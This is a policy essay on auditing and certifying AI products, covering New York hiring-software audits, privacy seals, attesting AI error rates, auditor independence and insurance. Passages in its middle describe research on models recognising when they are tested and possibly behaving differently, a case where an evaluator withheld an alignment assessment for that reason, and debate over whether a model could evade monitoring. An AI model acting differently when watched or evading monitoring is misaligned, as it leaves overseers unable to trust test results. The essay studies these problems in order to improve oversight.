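Missing data can reverse the result. Suppose software selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The law's main measure, the impact ratio, divides a group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate, so the ratio for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. That just satisfies a common American rule of thumb, which treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. But suppose there were also 50 applicants whose sex nobody recorded. If all of them were women the software rejected, the ratio for women would fall to 0.53. If all were women it selected, women's selection rate would be 1.2 times men's.

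Gerchick and colleagues applied this reasoning to the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data. In the worst case, which they accept is unlikely, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure was 28%, which is still a lot of uncertainty to leave out of a reassuring summary.

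Some companies made sweeping claims anyway. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". One auditor gave passes even where data were missing for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed anyone. The auditor may still have failed some clients that didn't publish their results.

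The law also shows how an early standard can preserve a bad measure. For software that scores applicants, auditors must compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and half of each group score above it. The impact ratio is 1, which indicates parity. But if the employer interviews only the 50 highest scorers, and 40 of them are men, women's chance of an interview is a quarter of men's. The required calculation misses this because it compares the groups at the median instead of at the employer's cut-off.

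An auditor could add a second calculation at the real cut-off, but auditors rarely go beyond what the law requires. Nearly every audit that Gerchick and colleagues read covered only the required categories of sex and race, leaving out age and disability. If an AI standard required a single test for harmful answers, suppliers would probably improve their results on that test and have little reason to pay for a better one.

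Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point to the opposite problem in the same law, which leaves auditors to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. A law can therefore be too rigid about which measure auditors use and too vague about how they carry out the audit. Delaying a standard would avoid that rigidity but leave every auditor to choose their own methods.

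Official enforcement added little. The New York State Comptroller audited how the city's consumer and worker protection department enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. They also made test calls to the city's hotline, which misrouted 75% of them.

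The department's record weakens a common defence of audit reports, which is that business customers and regulators will read them more carefully than ordinary website visitors look at seals. The department had the authority and the documents, but it overlooked most of what the Comptroller's staff noticed. Enforcement may improve, since the department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

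### When a seal can carry information

Edelman's study also includes evidence in favour of certification. Only 1.0% of sites with the BBBOnLine privacy seal were untrustworthy, less than half the rate for other sites. BBBOnLine belonged to the Better Business Bureau, a network of organisations that handle consumer complaints. Applicants had to join a local bureau, have a satisfactory complaint record and meet about three dozen privacy rules.

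The result is encouraging but weak, since it depends on three untrustworthy sites out of 287. If BBBOnLine's members had been no better than average, about seven would have been untrustworthy, and chance alone would produce three or fewer about 7% of the time. Edelman's regressions also showed no statistically significant advantage. For sites with forms or downloads, Edelman writes that the result holds, but the table gives a negative estimate for BBBOnLine.

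TRUSTe and BBBOnLine both charged the companies they certified, up to $7,999 and $7,000 a year respectively, so payment by the certified company can't explain the difference between the two seals. A more likely explanation is that BBBOnLine checked applicants in detail, while TRUSTe mostly accepted what they wrote about themselves. The Better Business Bureau gave less scrutiny to each of the roughly fifty thousand members of its separate "Reliability" seal, and Edelman found them somewhat less trustworthy than those with the privacy seal, which supports this explanation.

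Detailed checks help partly because they cost careless suppliers more. Suppose a seal brings any supplier $100,000 in extra profit. If every supplier can get it by spending $30,000 on paperwork, they all have a reason to buy it. If a careless supplier must first spend $300,000 fixing its product, only careful suppliers will find the seal worthwhile. The certifier can then charge every supplier the same fee and still attract better ones.

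By this reasoning, AIUC-1's technical tests should make it more informative than a certificate based on documents alone, provided that unsafe agents fail them. Repeating the tests quarterly also helps, because a supplier can't just prepare for one inspection. The controls that a company can satisfy with paperwork are more like TRUSTe's. ISO/IEC 42001 has useful protections, such as accreditation and the draft rule against certifiers advising their clients, but a careless company can buy well-written procedures for much less than it would cost to make a model reliable.

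Strict checking also limits how many companies can take part. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 privacy certificates and had a backlog of applications when Edelman wrote, and it later closed the scheme to new applicants. An AI certifier that tests every product properly could face the same problem, and a rival with an easier test could attract the customers who don't want to wait.

### Publishing results without a seal

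The alternative is to publish what the auditor found and let readers judge it. For the hiring software, an employer would see the error rate, the missing data and the auditor's cut-off, without a badge suggesting that someone had already decided the product was good enough. Gerchick and colleagues could find the faults in New York's audits only because the law made employers publish figures. A pass mark would have hidden the missing applicants and the random scores.

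Researchers at Cornell University, Data & Society and Consumer Reports found that job seekers in New York can't be expected to find or use the published audits, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that a public agency collect all the audits on one page. They also want each audit to state the tool's version and remain available after the next audit, because some employers or auditors had replaced old results with new ones at the same web address.

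A central page would help journalists and researchers more than it would help someone applying for five jobs in an evening. People in a hurry need a summary, and if nobody independent provides one, sellers will write their own. A small company choosing an AI agent could have the same difficulty, because it may have no staff who know whether a 2% error rate on one test is better than 3% on another.

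Companies also have good reasons not to publish bad figures. An employer that posts a low impact ratio may give evidence to people who want to sue it for discrimination. Wright and colleagues calculate that fines under Local Law 144 would total at most $547,500 a year, and note that other legal action could cost far more. Some employers may therefore prefer to risk the fine. An AI developer would face a similar choice about publishing how often its agent leaked files. A seal keeps the figures private, so more companies may agree to an audit, but customers learn much less.

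Edelman suggests that regulators could collect complaints about certified companies and publish the totals, as the US Department of Transportation does for airlines. This could work with or without a seal, and it would let customers see how certified AI suppliers behaved after their audits. Complaints would miss harms that nobody notices, including most unfair rejections by hiring software, but a public count would make it harder for a certifier to dismiss 3,416 complaints in a row.

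## Whether measured results can be attested, and for how long

A published error rate helps a buyer only if somebody independent can check it and it still describes the product on sale. Accountants disagree about whether they can vouch for such a figure. Even if they can, AI products change so often that the figure may be out of date before the auditor signs the report.

In *Can We Truly Audit AI?*, the US accounting and advisory firm LBMC argues that an outside auditor can give reasonable assurance on the controls around generative AI but not on its output. Its reason is that the output varies, so no auditor could be confident that it would be complete and accurate. The auditor could still confirm that nobody had tampered with the model's instructions, or that staff reviewed the output as the company requires.

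Others in the profession want to go further. Bloomberg Tax's *Global Accounting Bodies Call on Firms to Check AI Systems* (2025) reports that in August 2025, EY and the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA) called for checks on the technical performance of AI systems as well as on governance and legal compliance. Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance* cites a joint report that found many firms already test whether AI systems meet specific performance criteria. These tests don't necessarily end in a formal opinion, so the finding doesn't refute LBMC.

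The two sides are partly talking about different statements. Suppose the maker of the hiring software adds a feature that answers recruiters' questions about CVs, such as whether an applicant has a nursing licence. It could make three claims:

- "Every answer is correct." No auditor could support this, for the reason LBMC gives.
- "In October, the feature got 20 of these 1,000 questions wrong." An auditor can check this against records.
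- "The feature will be wrong about 2% of the time." This is a forecast, and it depends on what recruiters ask and whether the product changes.

LBMC's argument rules out the first claim but not the second. A buyer cares most about the third, so the value of attesting AI metrics depends on how well past test results predict performance in later use.

### How auditors attest emissions

Auditors already give opinions on quantities that nobody measures directly. A delivery company, for example, estimates its carbon dioxide emissions by multiplying the diesel it bought by a standard factor, roughly 2.7 kg per litre, so 100,000 litres become about 270 tonnes. The auditor traces the litres to invoices, checks that the factor is correct and repeats the multiplication. Because the method is fixed, a second auditor should get nearly the same answer.

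"Scope 3" emissions, which come from a company's suppliers and customers, are much less certain because the company has to estimate what other businesses did. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which wrote ISAE 3000, has a new standard for assurance of sustainability information, ISSA 5000. According to IAASB's *ISSA 5000 FAQ* (2025), it replaces ISAE 3000 for such information covering periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026. An AI error rate would still fall under the general standards, but auditors could borrow methods from sustainability assurance.

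Like the older standards, the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISSA 5000 General Requirements for Sustainability Assurance Engagements* (2025) requires criteria to allow reasonably consistent measurement. In judging whether criteria are relevant, the auditor may also consider whether they require the company to explain the uncertainty in very uncertain figures.

An auditor can give a clean conclusion on an uncertain figure. In one model report in IAASB's *Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025), the auditor finds no material misstatement but warns that the scope 3 emissions figures involve "significant estimation uncertainty" and that they are harder to compare across companies, which may use different acceptable methods. According to ACCA, the more uncertain the information, the more the auditor concentrates on whether the assumptions, methods and disclosures are reasonable.

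For reasonable assurance on an estimate, ISSA 5000 requires the auditor to do at least one of three things. Each has an equivalent for the CV feature:

- The auditor can test how management made the estimate. For the CV feature, this means checking how the company chose the 1,000 questions and marking a sample of the answers again.
- The auditor can make an independent estimate or range, by putting new questions to the feature.
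- The auditor can look at what happened afterwards, up to the date of the report. Recruiters' corrections in November would be useful evidence about October's 2%.

The comparison with emissions is limited because an emissions figure covers past activity, such as last year's diesel use, whereas a buyer of an AI system wants last month's test to predict next month's answers. A tonne of carbon dioxide is also the same for every company, but a 2% error rate on easy questions may be worse than 5% on hard ones. Auditors can attest an uncertain figure produced by a fixed method, as they do for emissions, but AI developers may not have suitable methods yet.

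### What an AI metric would need

If the CV feature gets 20 of 1,000 questions wrong, its measured error rate is 2%. A different set of 1,000 questions from the same source would probably give a slightly different figure. A 95% confidence interval, the usual way to express this uncertainty, runs from about 1.3% to 3.1% here. The result would support a claim that the error rate is below 3.5%, but not that it is below 2.5%.

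The interval and the auditor's assurance cover different uncertainties. If the auditor gives reasonable assurance, the reader can rely on the company having run the test as described and counted 20 errors. The interval shows how far the measured 2% may be from the error rate on all questions of the same kind. An auditor could be almost certain of the count even if the test were too small to be useful.

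Small differences between suppliers' error rates are often weak evidence that one product is better. If one product got 20 of 1,000 questions wrong and a competitor got 30, the competitor's error rate would be 50% higher, but chance could easily explain the gap. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing true error rates of 2% and 3%, a tester would need about 3,800 questions for each product. Fewer may be enough if both products answer the same questions.

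Before the test, the company would have to write down a protocol covering at least:

- the model version, instructions, tools and settings
- the kind of questions the result is meant to represent, and how the company sampled them
- how it kept the questions away from anyone who could train or adjust the model on them
- what counts as wrong, including how to treat refusals, partial answers and timeouts
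- how many times it asked each question, and how it combined the answers
- who or what marked the answers, and how often the marker makes mistakes

How "wrong" is defined can greatly change a measured result. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures how often a model guesses when it can't answer a factual question correctly. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), it reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

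Suppose two models each answer 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, so both have 70% accuracy. On the remaining 300, the first gives 177 wrong answers and the second gives 12, and both leave the rest unanswered. The first model's error rate could be reported as 59% of the questions it didn't get right, 18% of all questions, or 20% of the answers it gave. An auditor could confirm any of these figures, but a buyer couldn't compare suppliers that chose different ones.

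### Rare but severe failures

An ordinary test provides little evidence about rare, serious failures. Suppose the feature could reveal one applicant's medical history to another employer, and testers see no such leak in 3,000 trials. The true rate could still be about 0.1%, as with an agent that resists 3,000 attacks. At a million uses a day, that would allow up to 1,000 leaks.

To bring the limit down to one leak a day, testers would need about three million trials without a failure. That many automated trials may be affordable for a simple text feature, but not for an agent that works for hours on each task.

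The accountants' preference for controls makes most sense for rare, serious errors. If the software keeps each employer's files in a separate store that the model can't reach, an auditor can inspect the barrier and try to get past it, which gives better evidence than a few thousand conversations without an error. Testing works better for common, minor errors, which are easy to measure and which a review of procedures may miss entirely. A useful report would therefore include measured rates for frequent errors, and evidence about barriers and attempted attacks for rare ones.

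### How consistent models are

A model can answer the same question correctly at one time and incorrectly at another. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested this by asking 18 models each of 544 questions six times. Most people find the questions easy. One, for example, asks how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants.

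The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then estimated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, which takes 16 right answers in a row. The same five models averaged 86%. Small differences between models also grew. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try but 29.4 points behind when all 16 answers had to be right.

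Some of the drop occurs because any model that makes occasional mistakes is less likely to get all 16 answers right than to get one right. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been spread at random, its score would have fallen from 97.8% on a single try to about 70% over 16. It scored 92.4%, so its errors must have clustered in certain questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time.

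Repeated answers to the same question are not independent evidence. If a company asks 100 questions ten times each and counts them as 1,000 independent trials, its confidence interval will probably be too narrow. The auditor should treat each question as the unit of analysis and report separately how often the answers changed.

These scores don't estimate everyday error rates, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed. But they show that an average can hide what matters to a particular buyer. A recruiter who asks one question and checks the answer can accept a score of 97%, but a company that lets an agent take 16 unsupervised steps needs to know how often all 16 are right.

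### Who marks the answers

Companies often use another AI model as a judge, because people can't mark millions of answers. The judge makes mistakes too. Suppose the CV feature is wrong 2% of the time, and the judge catches 90% of wrong answers but also rejects 1% of right ones. The measured rate will be:

0.90 × 2% + 0.01 × 98% ≈ 2.8%

An auditor could have people mark a sample to estimate the judge's two error rates, then use those rates to correct the judge's figure. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) sets out a statistical test of whether a model's failure rate exceeds a chosen threshold when the judge is imperfect. The test is designed to limit the risk of certifying an unreliable model, which is close to what an auditor needs.

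Judges can also disagree with one another. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) examined 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by MLCommons, an industry consortium with which Messing is affiliated. Terms involving the choice of judge accounted for 73% of the uncertainty in the average score, while the wording of the marking prompt on its own accounted for less than 0.5%.

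In Messing's safety and political-ideology examples, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small, so corrected intervals would be two to three times as wide. If the CV test had the same problem, its range of 1.3% to 3.1% would widen to run from near zero to 4% or 5%. Adding questions wouldn't solve the problem, because the same judge would score every new answer. Using three judges and three prompts cut the standard error in the safety example by about half, at nine times the cost.

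A standard could instead require everyone to use the same named judge. AILuminate has moved toward this by replacing its panel of judges with a fixed evaluator that gives the same mark each time. A shared judge would give different auditors consistent results, as the standard factor for diesel does. But they would all repeat the judge's mistakes, so someone would still have to compare its marks with those of human markers.

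### When a model recognises the test

A model can sometimes tell when it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) examined whether 12 models could distinguish records of tests from records of real use. Each model's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each commercial family the newest model scored highest.

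The study measures what models can recognise when asked, but a model that recognises a test may not behave differently because of it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises research finding that changing a model's awareness of a test can alter its safety-related behaviour, though the size and direction of the effect vary between models. A model might behave better because it thinks it is being watched, or worse because it concludes that nothing in the test is real. In some open-weight models, adding or removing explicit statements that they were in a test had little effect.

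An auditor who can't rule out that the model recognised the evaluation may have to disclaim an opinion. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites a case Anthropic disclosed in which an outside evaluator would not issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to know it was being evaluated.

The auditor can check for everyday errors more simply, by sampling real questions from the feature's logs, with personal details protected, and having people check the answers. The model gave those answers in real use, so there was no test for it to recognise. This won't work for dangerous behaviour that has never happened in real use, which is the main concern with frontier models.

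### Which safety questions have an agreed measure

| Question | State of the measure | What an auditor could attest now |
|---|---|---|
| How often does software sort items into the wrong category? | Published ISO/IEC methods exist | Precision and recall on a described sample |
| Does a hiring tool select groups at different rates? | New York law prescribes a calculation, which has known faults | The ratios, with the missing data and the cut-off disclosed |
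| How often does a chatbot state something false? | Many tests, with different definitions and judges | A rate under a named protocol |
| Does a model refuse clearly harmful requests? | Public benchmarks exist, but judges disagree on borderline cases | A rate on a named benchmark version with a named judge |
| Can an attacker manipulate an agent? | No fixed set of attacks can represent future ones | The success rate of the attacks tried |
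| Could a model help someone cause mass casualties? | Only indirect tests, with no agreed way to turn scores into risk | That the developer ran particular tests and reported them accurately |
| Does a model have hidden aims? | No agreed measure | The same, with no conclusion about the aims |

The first five questions are about behaviour that testers can count, so a standard could make the answers comparable by settling on a definition. For the last two, experts disagree about what the observations mean. METR and Anthropic disagreed about whether the same benchmark of covert abilities showed that a model could evade monitoring, and having an auditor attest to the score wouldn't have resolved that disagreement.

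*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a similar gap in how developers report whether models recognize tests. They use different metrics, some measuring what a model represents internally and others what it says or does. A reader can't tell from two such reports which model is more likely to recognize a test.

### How long a result lasts

A Type 2 report suits controls because the same approval procedure can apply to every version of a product released during the year. An error rate, however, applies only to the version on which it was measured. If the CV feature changed every week, a year's report would cover about 52 versions. If the auditor signed ten weeks after the period ended, as ANS's did, customers would already be using roughly the tenth version released since the end of the period.

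A yearly average could also hide a bad month. A feature that was wrong 1.4% of the time for eleven months and 9% of the time for one would have a yearly error rate of about 2%. The company should therefore report results by month or by version, even if the auditor signs only once a year.

A model can change while its name stays the same. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares API tests of ChatGPT-5 from August and October 2025 that scored harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations. In August the model showed roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful, and by October the ratio had reversed by a similar factor. ChatGPT-4o scored about the same both times, which suggests that ChatGPT-5 had changed rather than the test. A product built on ChatGPT-5 could have behaved very differently in October even if the company that built it had changed nothing.

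| When to retest | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Every year | Leaves time for a thorough examination | A harmful change lasts about six months on average before the next test |
| Every quarter | Cuts that delay to about six weeks | Still too slow for a product that changes weekly |
| After each material change | Can catch a problem before customers meet it | Misses changes that nobody noticed or recorded |

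These schedules work best together. Tests after a change cover the changes the company knows about, and quarterly tests, such as those AIUC-1 requires, catch unannounced updates and new kinds of use. The yearly examination can then focus on whether the company ran the other tests and recorded every change.

Auditing standards already link retesting to change. Under ISSA 5000, an auditor who wants to use last year's evidence about a control must find out whether the control has changed significantly. If a change affects the relevance of that evidence, the auditor must test the control again. Otherwise, the auditor can wait, but must test it at least once in every three engagements. Three years would be far too long to rely on a measured AI error rate, but the principle of retesting after a relevant change still applies.

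### What should count as a material change

A sensible test is whether a change could move a published figure outside its stated interval, or make something the company disclosed about the product untrue. Under that test, a standard could presume that these changes are material:

- a new model or new model weights, including a supplier's update under the same name
- a new tool or permission, such as letting an agent send payments that it could previously only draft
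- different instructions to the model, or a new source of data for it to search
- a weaker or missing safety filter
- a lower reasoning setting, which controls how much the model works through a problem before answering
- a new language, group of users or purpose
- a serious incident, or a clear rise in errors in live use

The reasoning setting belongs on the list because it affects results as well as cost. Kelly and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 68% on their consistency measure at its highest setting and 35% at low effort. Kaplan trained small open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning switched on, one model's answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of its training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share grew. The experiment used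 two small models that were deliberately trained to give bad advice, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere, but a test at one setting doesn't show how a model will behave at another.

Many companies could not afford to retest fully after every edited instruction. A company could instead compare the old and new versions on a fixed set of questions and publish how large a change the comparison could have missed. Kaplan recommends first comparing two samples from the same model, which shows how much of the apparent change is noise.

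"We found no change" means little without the number of questions tested. If the error rate rose from 2% to 4%, a test with 1,000 fresh questions for each version would detect the rise about three times in four. If it rose to 3%, the test would detect it less than a third of the time. A new permission should always require fresh tests, because the agent had no chance to misuse it in the earlier ones.

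A result could expire after a material change or after three months, whichever came first. The company could keep the old figure on its website with its dates and version, but couldn't present it as current. It shouldn't have to delay an urgent security fix for a retest, as long as it marked the result as pending.

### Evidence that would settle the dispute

The most direct experiment would give five audit firms the same model and protocol and have each choose its own 1,000 questions. If the true error rate is 2%, chance alone should produce results with a standard deviation of about 0.4 percentage points. If the firms' results varied much more than that, the protocol would be too loose to support an audit opinion. If they agreed, it would be hard to argue that auditors can't attest an AI system's measured results.

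Agreement wouldn't show that the test predicts real use. To check that, researchers could compare each product's attested error rate with the error rate in a sample of its live answers over the next three months. They could also give models the same tasks with and without signs that they are being tested. Large gaps would support the accountants' caution, at least for claims about future behaviour.

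Researchers should test the controls-only approach in the same way. They could take 100 suppliers with SOC 2 reports, measure their products' error rates and see whether suppliers with better AI controls have lower rates. If they do, buyers lose little when auditors decline to report on output. Otherwise, buyers can learn very little from a clean controls report about whether the product works.

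## Who should audit, who should pay and how much they should see

An auditor who can measure an AI system accurately may still have a reason not to report the result. In most audit markets, the audited company chooses the auditor, pays for the audit and decides whether to rehire the same firm the next year. Suppose the maker of the hiring software pays $60,000 a year for its audit. The auditor risks losing that fee for good if it qualifies its opinion, and will probably face no consequences if it overlooks the problem. Other suppliers may also notice which auditors are lenient.

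Evaluators of frontier models depend on developers for access as well as money, and those that charge nothing still need the access. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers take part voluntarily, so an evaluator that publishes a harsh finding may not get to see the next model.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what happens when someone other than the audited company chooses and pays the auditor comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment there with the state's pollution regulator, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

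Since 1996 the state had required heavily polluting plants to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and sent the regulator a report. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for a false report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one cost around 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

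The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

- Assignment: the researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Central payment: the auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever the report said.
- Back-checks: staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
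- Accuracy pay: in the second year, the half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for dust in chimney gases, but back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors reported 73% of plants as just below the limit, where a reading would look compliant without attracting attention. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

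The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from picking more honest firms.

Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, as measured in a survey about six months after the last audits. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the limits barely changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the average drop. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the estimate shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14.

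Every plant in the new system got all of its parts, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped at those plants when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing. They expect the parts to work best together. With back-checks alone, for example, an auditor could still profit from a reputation for leniency.

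### What carries over to AI

An AI scheme that relied only on safeguards like Gujarat's old ones would probably not do much better. Somebody also has to repeat some of the auditors' work. For the hiring software, the supplier could keep a frozen copy of the version the auditor tested. A second auditor would then test that copy with new questions under the same protocol and check whether the two error rates differed by more than chance would explain.

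Random back-checks deter cheating best when each auditor writes many reports. If an auditor invents ten reports and somebody rechecks a fifth of all reports at random, the auditor has about an 11% chance of escaping every check. An auditor who writes one report a year, for a single AI developer, would have an 80% chance of getting away with inventing it. For the six companies in the White House accord, rechecking every audit would be more sensible. Repeating all six audits in full would cost $1.8 million to $3.6 million a year at the estimated price of the lowest AI Assurance Level.

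The experiment is a poorer guide in other respects. Two engineers can measure the same chimney and expect similar numbers, but there is no agreed measure of whether a model has hidden aims, so a back-check could only confirm that the auditor ran the tests it described. Plants also had reason to fear an honest report because the regulator could close them or cut off their electricity, while the accord provides no such penalty. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms that could do much the same work, but an evaluator who specialises in biological weapons can't easily replace one who specialises in deceptive models.

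### Independence rules

Independence rules forbid auditors from having a stake in the result, for example by owning shares in the client or reviewing their own work. Their main advantage is that they already apply to accountants and licensing boards can enforce them. The accord has no such rules, so Desai argues that two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. One developer might hire a firm that had helped design the controls it was now judging, or agree a scope that left out the major risks.

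Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their conflicts of interest and independent review of their work. Desai's firm, Schellman, sells such assessments and would probably meet these requirements more easily than a small research group would. Developers could still choose and pay their assessors under these requirements.

The AICPA recently clarified its independence rules, which apply to attestation work such as SOC 2 as well as to financial audits. Its ethics committee had written most of the guidance with financial audits in mind. The revisions replace "period covered by the financial statements" with "period covered by the attest report" and apply to attestation engagements that begin on or after 15 June 2026 (AICPA, 2025). An accountant must be independent throughout the period the report covers, as well as while doing the work. A firm that ran a developer's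 monitoring system in March, for instance, would have trouble giving an opinion on that system for a period that includes March.

According to Mullins's *PEEC releases clarifying guidance on independence in SSAE engagements*, the revisions don't change how the AICPA meant the requirements to apply. NASBA, the association of the state boards that license accountants, describes them in its *Professional Standards Spotlight* (2026) as the first phase of a longer project. A separate rule that took effect on 15 September requires accountants to report when they intend to accept a job offer from an audit client, according to Journal of Accountancy's *PEEC releases guidance on attest client association simultaneous employment*. A similar rule would be useful in AI, where people often move between developers and the groups that evaluate them.

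These rules bind accountants but not evaluators such as METR, and they don't stop the client from paying the auditor. They also barely address the small number of frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues note that other fields treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. An auditor that earned all its fees equally from the accord's six companies would get about 17% from each. Many AI experts also own shares in the companies they might audit. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the audited company but let other team members do so if they disclose it.

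### Accreditation

Accreditation covers auditors' competence, which independence rules don't. Brundage and colleagues propose a programme with a basic grade for individuals and extra endorsements for subjects such as cybersecurity or biosecurity. Academics could qualify by taking supplementary training, which would enlarge the pool of auditors. California's registry could list each auditor's endorsements.

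Accreditation can miss bad audits because the accreditor sees only a few, and the auditor knows it is being watched. Gujarat's regulator recertified its auditors every two years, but the false reports continued. Accreditation for one kind of work is also weak evidence of competence at another. Sensiba has been accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 since May 2025, but that doesn't show it can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities.

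### Pooled fees and assigned auditors

Paying auditors from a pooled fund comes closest to what worked in Gujarat. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, starting with members of the Frontier Model Forum. An auditor paid by the fund would not lose its fee by upsetting one developer.

An auditor could still upset all of the Forum's members, since they are the companies it would audit. If they also controlled the fund, they could favour lenient auditors as a group. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* suggests that no evaluation body should depend on a single funder and that AI companies should have no seats on its board. A state agency could go further and assign the auditors itself. Purely random assignment would waste scarce expertise, so the agency would have to draw from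 a shortlist of people qualified for each risk, and for some risks only one person might qualify.

Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular way to pay auditors, because there is little evidence beyond studies like the one in Gujarat. They wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026, but the six companies have promised to hire their own auditors by that date.

### Insurers that bear the losses

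An insurer loses money if it believes a falsely favourable report, so it has a reason to pay for an accurate one. Brundage and colleagues think this makes insurers natural clients for auditors. The insurer could choose the auditor, pay the bill out of premiums and charge careless developers more.

However, some large insurers would rather avoid the risk. According to S&P Global, citing the Financial Times, AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for claims involving AI. AI losses can also far exceed the limit of a typical policy. Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* reports that AIUC's policies cover up to $50 million. For a sense of scale, Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion, 30 times that limit, to settle a copyright case, although that was a different kind of claim. An insurer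 pays nothing beyond the policy limit, so it has little financial reason to care whether an accident causes $100 million or $100 billion in losses.

AIUC is unusual because it also writes the standard. Insurance Journal's *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed* (2025) presents the combination as a strength, since safer agents get better insurance terms. AIUC could also learn from claims which requirements matter. Because it updates its standard every quarter, it could respond much faster than an ISO committee.

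But an insurer that fears a certain kind of loss can either make the standard stricter, which helps everyone, or exclude the loss from its policies, which helps only the insurer. Suppose certified agents keep sending payments to the wrong accounts. AIUC could require better safeguards, or it could go on certifying the agents and stop covering misdirected payments. Buyers could detect the second response by comparing the certificate with the policy's exclusions. If the policy excludes a risk that the certificate is supposed to address, they should give the exclusion more weight than the certificate.

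AIUC's investors include Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, and a former Anthropic employee runs the company. AIUC may certify agents built on models from Anthropic and from Anthropic's competitors, so buyers should know about these ties. A cleaner arrangement would be for an outside body to write the standard while AIUC kept the insurance business.

### Liability for false opinions

If people who relied on a careless opinion could sue the auditor, rubber-stamping would become expensive. Nobody would have to detect the carelessness in advance, because the victims would investigate once something went wrong.

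Such large liabilities may deter good auditors, though. Suppose an auditor charges $500,000 and could face a $100 million claim. Even a 0.5% chance of losing would make the expected loss equal to the whole fee, so the auditor would be wise to turn down the riskiest developers, which most need an audit. Auditors may also fear being sued by a developer whose share price fell after an honest but unfavourable report.

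Brundage and colleagues suggest legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice, as long as victims still have someone to sue. Lawmakers could protect auditors strongly against claims by the audited company and much less against claims by people the report misled. But until auditors agree on criteria, courts will struggle to decide whether a wrong opinion was also careless.

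### A supervisor of auditors

After the accounting fraud at Enron, Congress created the PCAOB in 2002 to inspect the auditors of listed companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar non-profit body for AI, with standards that governments approve and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It could assign a second auditor to repeat an audit with the same access, much like a Gujarat back-check. Many of its board members would come from outside both AI and auditing, and several governments could appoint them, to keep the industry from controlling the body.

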